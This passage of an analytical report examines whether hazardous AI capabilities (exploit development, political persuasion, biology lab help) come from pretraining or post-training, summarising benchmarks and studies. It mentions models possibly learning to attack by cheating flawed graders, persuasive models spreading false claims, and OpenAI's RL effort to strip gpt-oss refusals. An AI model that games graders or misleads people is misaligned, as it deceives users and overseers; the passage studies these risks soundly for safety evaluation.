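Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

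#### Exploiting flaws and finding them

The clearest gains were in exploit development. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws that developers have since fixed. With two hours per task and some security defences turned off, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

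ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to gain full control of the component. With the standard harness, no other model did this for any flaw in six attempts at each. One other model did it for two flaws with a privately developed harness, which shows that it had some ability the standard harness didn't elicit. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

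Earlier models had some of this skill. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the comparison that Claw Times reports. This resembles the sharpening that RL often produces, but because these are two different models, the comparison can't show whether Mythos Preview had the same rare ability before its RL.

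A large number of exploits can also come from just a few flaws. In a more formal Firefox test, almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws. It still outperformed the older models when the testers removed those two. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the removal. The testers suspect it had recognised the best two flaws but couldn't turn them into attacks, and succeeded more often when it had to try others. If so, Sonnet 4.6 could already judge which flaws were promising but lacked the skill to exploit them.

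It is harder to say how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, after Anthropic's partners began using the model. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing time.

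There is some evidence that they could have. The security startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw in selected code is easier than finding it in a whole program. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, but only one was real, and it was minor. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this area is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

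### Did cyber skills rise faster than coding skills?

If Anthropic trained specifically for cyber, we would expect cyber scores to rise more than coding scores. The coding and mathematics figures below come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary by the security company Adaptive Security, and from Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Percentage-point gains are hard to compare when scores are near 100% on one test and near zero on another, so the last column compares the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate.

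| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, fixing bugs | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 65.4% | 82.0% | 2.4 |
| USAMO 2026, competition mathematics | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 |
| CyberGym, triggering a described flaw | 67% | 83% | 2.4 |
| ExploitGym, building a working exploit | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 |

The answer depends on which cyber test we use. CyberGym scores improved about as much as Terminal-Bench scores and less than SWE-bench scores. The CyberGym gain is even smaller if we use the 74 percent that Epoch AI now gives for Opus 4.6. ExploitGym scores improved much more than scores on either coding test.

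Yet the largest gain was in mathematics. Millidge could reply that Anthropic targeted mathematics too, since he credits targeted RL with the earlier leaps in olympiad mathematics. But if the mathematics gain came from better general reasoning, the exploit gain could have too. Odds are also an imperfect way to compare gains across tests, because they move faster on a test whose tasks are all about equally hard, and the mathematics figure comes from a single competition.

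Anthropic's index of general capability also rose unusually fast. Depending on where the company divided the timeline, recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress. Based on interviews with the staff involved, Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to human research, but it keeps the details secret. That research might have involved a better RL method, more security tasks or neither.

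OpenAI's system cards add little to this comparison. The cards that Epoch AI uses for its index give scores on capture-the-flag challenges, web exploits and simulated networks, but readers can't tell from these scores where a skill came from. Some scores also allow many attempts, such as OpenAI's main capture-the-flag figure, which is pass@12 and can therefore hide sharpening by RL.

### Two snapshots of one model

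Some of the jump in cyber skills seems to have come late in training. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the version that partners received in April. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, and the April version was much stronger.

The AI Security Institute's results fit this. In the institute's first tests, Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second simulated network called Cooling Tower. A month later, the institute reported that the model had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That result alone is weak evidence, because if both versions had ten attempts and equal skill, all three successes would come from the same version about 21 percent of the time. Epoch AI's comparison is stronger evidence because it draws on more tests.

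Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Staff could already use it at work, so it had presumably been through some post-training, and the later improvement probably came from more post-training. This doesn't show whether the extra training involved security tasks or just more coding.

Anthropic could narrow down the possible explanations without any new training by publishing coding and cyber scores for both snapshots. If exploit development improved sharply between them while coding hardly improved, Millidge's explanation would look much more plausible.

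### Models trained without cyber tasks

Anthropic's later models provide the best public evidence, because the company says it did not train some of them on cyber tasks. In its July announcement of Claude Opus 5, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, but that Opus 5 still improved substantially at them as it became more capable overall.

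Opus 5 is especially good at finding flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that in a test on open-source programs, it found vulnerabilities 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5 at developing exploits, succeeding on 4 challenges compared with 13.

The first result strongly supports Anthropic's claim that cyber skills can follow from general ones. A model doesn't need deliberate security practice to match Mythos 5 at finding flaws, unless a lot of security material got into Opus 5's training unnoticed. Outsiders can test part of this, since Anthropic lets customers at every access level use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

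The second result fits poorly with the claim that exploit development simply follows from coding ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as state of the art on evaluations of coding and knowledge work, so if the claim were true, Opus 5 should have come closer to Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations.

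Extra cyber training for the Mythos models would explain this gap, but so would their size. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks Opus 5 can't string many exploits together as Mythos 5 can partly because it lacks that training. He also suggests that some difficult tasks call for a larger model. Comparing the two finished models can't separate these causes, because the models differ in both training and size.

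Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after Mythos Preview, suggests that a developer may be able to improve a model's coding without improving its cyber skills by the same amount. The Decoder reports that the model's coding improved greatly and that Anthropic tried to hold back its cyber skills during training. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, those skills stayed at about the level of Opus 4.6. It would take further training of the model to tell whether Anthropic prevented it from acquiring the skills or only discouraged it from using them.

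Anthropic's descriptions of these models also suggest that it sees cyber training as a real option. It calls the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities" and attributes that model's cyber skills to its general ones. A company wouldn't bother to leave out cyber tasks if it thought they made no difference. But this doesn't show that Anthropic used such tasks to train Mythos Preview.

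General training probably accounts for most of the models' ability to find flaws. For exploit development, the public evidence doesn't show how much of the ability came from security practice, model size or better general training. Anthropic's denial deserves some weight because the company has the training records, but it would deserve more if Anthropic defined what it means by explicit training.

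### An experiment that would decide the matter

Anthropic could start by publishing roughly how many tokens of security text, example sessions and RL tasks Mythos Preview was trained on at each stage, including security flaws presented as ordinary bugs. These figures would not help an attacker.

To measure what the security tasks contributed, Anthropic would need to go back to the checkpoint from just before RL and train several copies with equal compute:

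- one on the original mixture of tasks
- one on the same mixture, with ordinary coding tasks in place of everything related to security
- one on the original mixture with the flawed graders repaired

The company would then test every copy, and the starting checkpoint, on coding, finding flaws and developing exploits, with one attempt per task and with many. If the copy trained without security tasks kept nearly all of the exploit skill, Anthropic's account would be right. If it coded just as well but lost most of that skill, Millidge would be right. A large drop in exploit skill after the graders were repaired would support the idea that the model had learned to attack by cheating in training.

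Repeating the full RL would take a lot of compute, but Anthropic could run a shorter test on two copies of Opus 5, both kept internal. One copy would get a brief period of RL on security tasks, and the other would get the same amount on ordinary coding. If only the first caught up with Mythos 5 at exploit development, RL on security tasks would be enough to close the gap without a larger model.

Millidge expects that similar RL could bring existing open base models to about the level of Mythos Preview within a year, or by roughly April 2027, so he thinks keeping Mythos Preview's weights secret offers little protection. An open model that reached this level wouldn't by itself prove his account of where the skills came from, because it might have improved through ordinary coding practice or learned from Claude's outputs. Its developer would also have to train a copy without the security tasks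 and show that it fell well short.

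## Which stage makes a model persuasive?

Both pretraining and post-training make a model more persuasive. Among open models with identical post-training, more pretraining raised persuasiveness from almost nothing to about the level of GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. Among the leading models, differences in post-training seem to have mattered more than differences in size.

### Three experiments with 77,000 participants

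The main evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They count 76,977 participants across the three experiments but 42,357 separate people, because some took part more than once.

Participants answered three questions rating their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. They then discussed the position by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and answered the same questions again. The 707 positions included left-leaning and right-leaning views. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

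To isolate the effect of pretraining, the team gave open models of different sizes the same fine-tuning on 100,000 ordinary dialogues. The largest had used about 5,000 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. To study post-training, the team compared versions of the same model with and without training for persuasion. It also picked one of eight prompts at random for each conversation to measure the effect of prompting separately.

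The table gives each effect in points on the 100-point scale.

| What changed | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute, identical post-training | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Ten times the pretraining compute, developers' own post-training | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| SFT on persuasive dialogues, open models | +0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
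| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | +2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, closed models | +0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

### Scale or post-training?

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains in persuasion will probably come more from post-training and prompting than from larger models. They estimate that a model with ten times the compute of the largest ones they tested would be 1.6 points more persuasive, and one with a hundred times the compute would be 3.2 points more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than 3.2 points, although the team believes they were the same size.

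But this claim is about the next step up from the frontier. Over the whole range of open models, pretraining made the largest difference. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, shifted people's views by 1.2 points, which could be chance, while the largest, with 405 billion, shifted them by 8.7. A model evidently needs a lot of pretraining before it can persuade anyone.

The comparison also sets the largest difference the team found between two versions of one model against the average gain from scaling up. The team couldn't see what OpenAI changed in GPT-4o between August and March, and the update may have included more mid-training as well as new post-training.

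Total compute is an imperfect guide to persuasiveness even when post-training is the same. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion used almost equal pretraining compute, but their persuasive effects were 5.2 and 7.4 points, respectively. The Llama model was trained on nearly four times as many tokens. Parameter count may therefore matter more here than the amount of text, or Qwen's training data may have suited the task better.

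### How a small model caught up with GPT-4o

The team tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first, SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, had no clear effect. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how much the participant's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

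A short calculation shows when this should work. Suppose that the possible replies vary in persuasiveness with standard deviation σ, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with their true persuasiveness. If both follow a normal distribution, choosing the best-scoring of k replies improves the average reply by

ρ · σ · m_k,

where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20, so writing more replies soon stops helping much. The gain is also proportional to σ. The team suspects that this is why the method did less for closed models, whose replies to the same message may be more alike.

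Choosing replies this way raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's effect from 5.9 to 9.0 points. GPT-4o, with an estimated 50 times as much pretraining compute as that model, scored 8.6 in the same experiment. The 405-billion-parameter Llama, also with about 50 times as much, scored 7.6 without the reward model.

Fine-tuning the small model itself raised its persuasive effect only to 6.7 points. To match GPT-4o, it also needed a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o to score every set of replies. Hackenburg said in a statement from the University of Oxford that fine-tuning can make "very small, widely-available models" match huge proprietary ones at persuasion, but the experiment didn't quite test that, because the system that matched GPT-4o included a copy of it.

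The paper calls this post-training, but the method doesn't change the persuading model's weights. Llama could already write the winning replies, and the reward model selected them, much as pass@k scores a model on its best attempt. By the definitions used earlier, this is elicitation. A developer could try to train the skill into the small model by using the same scores as rewards in RL, but the team didn't test that.

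The reward model also needed a lot of human data. Its 56,283 conversations, at nine minutes each, come to about 8,400 hours. At £12 an hour, the participants' rate in a later study by some of the same researchers, that would cost about £100,000. As with dangerous biology, suitable data may be a bigger obstacle for a small group than computing power. The UK AI Security Institute seems to agree, since it withheld transcripts from the later study partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

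A rule that counts only pretraining compute would miss these changes, because it would give the same figure for both versions of GPT-4o and for the small Llama model with and without the reward model.

### More claims, and more false ones

The most successful prompt told the model to present facts and evidence. Prompts based on well-known psychological techniques did worse. Two of these techniques, appealing to the participant's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

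Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38). In a separate analysis, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75 percent among models post-trained by their developers.

This doesn't explain the reward model's effect well, though. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The 0.3 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not apply exactly to the reward model, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the reward model also chose better arguments or wording.

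Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with two professional fact-checkers' ratings. Prompting the March version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

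The false claims were probably a side effect. When the team told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A model that has to make 25 factual claims in a conversation may run out of true ones that support its side.

### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The models still beat the debaters by 4.6 points (95 percent interval 3.1 to 6.1). After 43 of the debaters received about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the models' lead over this group was 4.1 points.

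This study can't show which training stage makes a model persuasive, because it used finished commercial models with fixed prompts, and the models' sizes, training data and post-training all varied together. But one of the experiments suggests that the models' advantage over coached debaters depended on message length and speed. In earlier conversations, debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the models had written 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

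So the models' advantage seems to come from being able to say a lot quickly. The material presumably comes mostly from pretraining, since a model needs to know a little about almost any topic. Post-training probably affects how long its replies are and how readily it offers facts. Nobody has separated these contributions by giving a model's earlier checkpoints the same test.

The researchers favour the number of claims as the explanation, but the human results complicate this. The constrained models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation. The coached debaters were equally persuasive with fewer than five, by a rough calculation from the reported increase, so expert humans may persuade more with each claim.

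### Do the effects last?

Most of the persuasive effect fades. A month after the first experiment in 2025, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o had a smaller effect at first, but more of it lasted. In the supplement to the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the conversation's effect fell from 8.8 to 3.2 points and the message's from 6.1 to 3.0, so after a month the two had almost the same effect.

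For the 2026 study, the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The models' effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans' (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

The one-month follow-ups cover only GPT-4o without the reward model, so they don't show whether the gains from scale or from the reward model last. The effects reported for the different factors are all immediate.

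The setting may matter even more. Participants in both studies were paid to take surveys and talked for about 10 or 15 minutes on a subject the researchers had chosen. Few people would spend that long arguing about housing policy with a campaign's chatbot. Long, fact-heavy conversations were the most persuasive in the experiments, but they may also be the kind people are least willing to have outside a study.

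Attitudes on single policies may also be easier to change than votes. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an American experiment with more than 2,000 people. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This shift is less than half of GPT-4o's effect on policy attitudes, though the participants, questions and models were different.

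The best evidence that AI persuasion affects behaviour comes from a fundraising experiment, the last in the 2026 study. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked with professional fundraisers (interval 11.3 to 18.1). When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either kind of conversation.

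### Is persuasion a hazardous capability?

A model that raises more money for a children's charity isn't obviously dangerous, and giving people facts is usually considered a good way to change their minds. The 2025 study cites Simon, Altay and Mercier, who argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that cheap, effective persuasion could help small campaigns as well as powerful ones.

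The stronger reason for concern is that people seem unable to tell when a model is misleading them. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. Someone running thousands of such conversations could spread a lot of false information without much resistance, even if each conversation had only a small lasting effect.

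Data filtering would be a poor defence. To make a model unpersuasive about immigration or taxes, a developer would have to remove most of the information about them from its training data, which would make the model useless to people who want to learn about them. Training for accuracy looks more promising. In the 2025 study, SFT on persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims in the open models by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. Hackenburg and colleagues weren't trying to improve accuracy, so training aimed at it might raise it more.

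## Is a hazardous capability a product of knowledge and skill?

Many harmful tasks need both facts and the skill to use them. Facts come mostly from pretraining, while reasoning and agent skills come mostly from later stages, so neither pretraining nor later training introduces the capability alone. This rough picture is reasonable, but its simplest version, in which success equals knowledge multiplied by skill, fits the few available measurements poorly and omits much that matters in a laboratory.

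### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a task succeeds only if the model recalls certain facts and also reasons correctly with them. If the two are independent, then

P(success) = P(knowledge) × P(skill).

The numbers in this example are invented. A model trained on an unfiltered corpus recalls the facts with probability 0.9, and one trained on a filtered corpus with probability 0.1. RL raises the chance of correct reasoning from 0.05 to 0.6.

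| Corpus | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% | 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% |
| Unfiltered | 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% |

RL adds 5.5 points to the filtered model and 49.5 to the unfiltered one. The facts that filtering removes add 4 points without RL and 48 with it. Each factor therefore adds much more when the other is present.

This could easily mislead evaluators. An evaluator who tested the unfiltered model before and after RL would see its score rise from 4.5 to 54 percent and conclude that RL introduced the capability. Another who compared the two finished models would see scores of 6 and 54 percent and conclude that pretraining introduced it.

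The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. RL's share is (5.5 + 49.5)/2 = 27.5 points, and knowledge's is (4 + 48)/2 = 26. These sum to the full 53.5-point difference between the worst and best models. But 44 of those points appear only when both factors are present, and the method splits them equally between the two.

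That divides credit fairly but is a poor guide to decisions. A developer who plans to run RL anyway should expect filtering to lower the success rate by 48 points, not 26. The method also requires many models, since five training stages give 32 combinations to test, and some of them, such as RL without pretraining, make little sense.

### Long tasks exaggerate small gains

Skill is often itself a product of the success rates of a task's steps, as the earlier 50-step example showed. If a model is 90 percent reliable at each step of a 20-step task, it finishes 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of its attempts. At 98 percent per step, it finishes about 67 percent. RL that only makes each step more reliable can therefore appear to have taught the model the whole task.

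Giving the model more attempts doesn't always reveal the difference. At 70 percent per step, the model finishes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so an evaluator who allowed 64 attempts would have only a 5 percent chance of seeing a success. Scoring each step separately would show that the model can already do most of them. On the AI Security Institute's simulated network, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of 32 steps but never finished.

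By the same arithmetic, if one of the 20 steps depends on a fact that the model recalls 10 percent of the time, the model can succeed in at most 10 percent of its attempts, however reliable RL makes the other 19 steps.

### Sudden abilities in image models

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) found that an ability with several parts can appear abruptly in small image generators. The researchers trained models on pictures showing only some combinations of shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small), and tracked when the models learned to draw the other combinations.

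The model first learned to draw combinations that differed from a training example in only one property. The ability to draw a small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two properties, appeared suddenly around the fortieth pass through the data. The model had been slow to learn to change colours, and until it could, its progress on shape and size didn't produce the right picture.

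The team's simple model of this gives each of n parts a chance p of being learned at each time step. If the parts are independent and the model never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.05, the chance that the model has learned any given part is 64 percent after 20 steps and 95 percent after 60. The chance that it has learned all of ten parts rises from about 1 percent to 62 percent over the same interval.

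Some of the suddenness comes from how the team measured success. They multiplied the probabilities that three classifiers gave for the correct shape, colour and size. An average of the same probabilities rose much more smoothly. Multiplying is still the better choice for a task that fails when any part is wrong.

Later experiments with language models suggest that the formula is incomplete, because combining known parts can itself be a skill that a model has to learn. Yuan and colleagues' model already knew every invented function but needed RL to get good at combining them.

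Okawa and colleagues also found that the models needed a minimum number of examples to learn a property, about 10 for colour and more for shape. They suggest that a filter needn't be perfect if it leaves fewer examples than that, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that RL could build on 1 percent exposure but not 0.1 percent. However, they warn against applying results from such simple models directly to large ones.

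### Do facts and reasoning multiply on science tests?

A good test of whether capability is a product of knowledge and skill would compare the same model with and without the relevant facts, and with and without reasoning training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's worked answers to mathematics and science questions. They also had R1 extract general facts from its own reasoning about each test question, then put those facts in the prompt. In the comparison condition, the facts came from the tested model's own reasoning, so the prompt gave it no new information.

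The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on part of LAB-Bench, a test of biology research tasks.

| Model and test | Neither | R1's facts | Reasoning training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA | 34.2 | 47.2 | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama, GPQA | 29.1 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen, LAB-Bench | 30.9 | 41.4 | 33.8 | 43.9 |
| Llama, LAB-Bench | 34.4 | 42.3 | 36.6 | 48.7 |

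The gains from facts and reasoning training mostly add. On GPQA, R1's facts raised the original Qwen model's score by 13.0 points and the reasoning-trained model's by 13.7. If the two effects multiplied, the facts should have helped the trained model much more. Multiplying the effects on points above the 25 percent expected from guessing gives a score of about 63 percent for Qwen with both, while adding them gives 53.8. The model scored 54.5. Only Llama on LAB-Bench gained clearly more from the facts after reasoning training (12.0 points compared with 7.9), and those scores were noisy.

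Despite these results, knowledge and skill could still multiply on individual questions. The models may have lacked only a fact on some questions and only a reasoning step on others. The average gains would then add even if every question required both. The original models also already had some knowledge and reasoning ability, whereas the factors in the invented example were close to zero. Choosing which facts are relevant is part of reasoning, so R1's facts may have supplied some skill too.

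The biology scores show that knowledge was scarcer than reasoning skill in these small models. On LAB-Bench, reasoning training alone added 2 to 3 points, while the facts alone added 8 to 10. But the reasoning training was SFT, so RL could have a different effect.

RL on biology questions may add knowledge as well as skill. In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) compiled 345,000 questions from about 78,000 research articles and used RL on biology questions from this collection to train an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. It improved by 9.12 percent over its starting model on biology tests. Because the questions came from research papers, the model may have learned facts as well as better reasoning.

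Another study seems to offer strong evidence that reasoning depends on knowledge. In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) wrote 144 pairs of science problems. The two problems in a pair take the same steps to solve but require different facts, for example about gases in one and acids in the other. They tested five pairs of models, each with one model that used reasoning and one that didn't. When reasoning helped with a pair of problems, it helped with only one of the two in 91 percent of cases, which they took as a sign that the gain depended on knowledge.

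That percentage is much less informative than it looks, because reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one on only about 5 percent of the problems. If those gains had been distributed at random, about 97 percent of the pairs with a gain would have had it on one side only. Abdaljalil and colleagues do describe their figure as an upper bound.

Two of the model pairs were a single model with reasoning switched on and off. On biology questions from several tests, switching it on raised Qwen3-32B's score by 2.9 points and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 0.6, which is within the margin of error. Switching reasoning on doesn't change the weights, so the comparison can't show what reasoning training contributed. The prompt also told the models to think step by step in both modes.

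### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make this open-weight model with further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes using RL to stop the model from refusing, and then to improve its performance in biology and cyberattacks.

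Biology scores rose substantially, which the team attributes mostly to the model no longer refusing and to web browsing. Cyber scores barely moved. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. Most cyber failures came from weak general agent skills. For example, the model wasted time on slow commands or gave up on a promising approach too soon.

So different factors limited the model in each domain. In biology, it needed willingness and access to information, both fairly easy to add. In cyber, it needed better agent skills, and the extra practice improved them little. Since gpt-oss had already been through a lot of RL, the experiment shows only what a little more RL could add, not what the earlier RL had contributed.

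Refusal is the clearest example of a multiplying factor. On one biology test, the released model scored zero regardless of its knowledge, because it refused every question.

The study also provides some evidence about pretraining data. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general scores and no such reduction. The remaining half may have covered most of the same facts, and the two models differed in other ways, so this result doesn't show that the facts came from somewhere else. Removing nearly all the relevant documents, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do, is a much stronger test.

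Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning. They suggest that further pretraining on the removed documents might have improved the model more than RL did, but they didn't test this.

The modified model remained weaker overall than OpenAI's o3. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the "High" risk level in either domain.

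### Novices in a real laboratory

A model may have both knowledge and skill without being much help to someone at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the web, including videos, but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

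Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The team pooled results across tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

The trial had little power to detect a benefit in the core sequence because so few people finished it. The team had expected 19 percent of the web-only group to finish. With the actual numbers, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

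Some results suggested that the models helped. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 percent of the web-only group, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The trial can't show how much a 2026 model would help. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Models' test scores have kept rising since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model scored 61 percent on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, compared with 31 percent for human experts.

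But text questions can't measure everything that laboratory work requires, since people often have to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. The report also describes a virology test, but excludes the 172 of its 279 questions that involve images.

### What the product leaves out

Hands-on skill is a third factor. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach sterile technique better than reading about it.

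However, poor hands-on skill alone can't explain why AI help made so little difference. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, AI help made novices 4.16 times as successful on computer-based biology tasks. Suppose success in the laboratory is the same product multiplied by hands-on skill, h, which is equal in both groups. This would lower both groups' success rates but not change the ratio between them, so the AI group should still be about four times as successful. Even the top of the trial's interval, 2.62, is well below that.

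Other explanations are therefore needed. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the laboratory tasks, and novices may have been unable to spot these mistakes. The web-only group could also find much of the same information in videos and articles. The two ratios come from different studies, so differences in the tasks, participants or models may explain some of the gap.

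The user's skill also matters. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, so the models couldn't help them judge what they were seeing. Experts know better what to ask and which answers to distrust, so the same model could be much more useful to them.

Equipment and materials matter too. The trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and all supplies, which someone working alone would have to obtain. An agent that could operate automated laboratory equipment might make up for a person's lack of manual skill, but a text-only test would miss that. O'Brien and colleagues likewise point out that causing real biological harm might require using tools and interpreting images. Training affects only some of these factors, so an evaluation of the model alone can't measure the whole product.

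### Search can replace memory

The product assumes that a model without the facts will fail, but it may be able to look them up. Suppose that it recalls a fact with probability m and, independently, finds it by searching with probability s. The chance that it gets the fact one way or the other is

1 − (1 − m)(1 − s).

In the invented example, with search at s = 0.8, the filtered model has the facts 82 percent of the time and the unfiltered one 98 percent. With skill at 0.6, they succeed 49 and 59 percent of the time, so filtering lowers success by about 10 percentage points, compared with 48 without search. The browsing results for gpt-oss are consistent with this, as is the finding by O'Brien and colleagues that filtered models could use dangerous facts included in the prompt.

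If RL teaches a model to search well, then RL supplies some of the knowledge that the calculation had credited to pretraining. But the model can find only facts that someone has written down and that a search can reach, which excludes a lot of laboratory know-how.

### Knowledge and skill depend on each other

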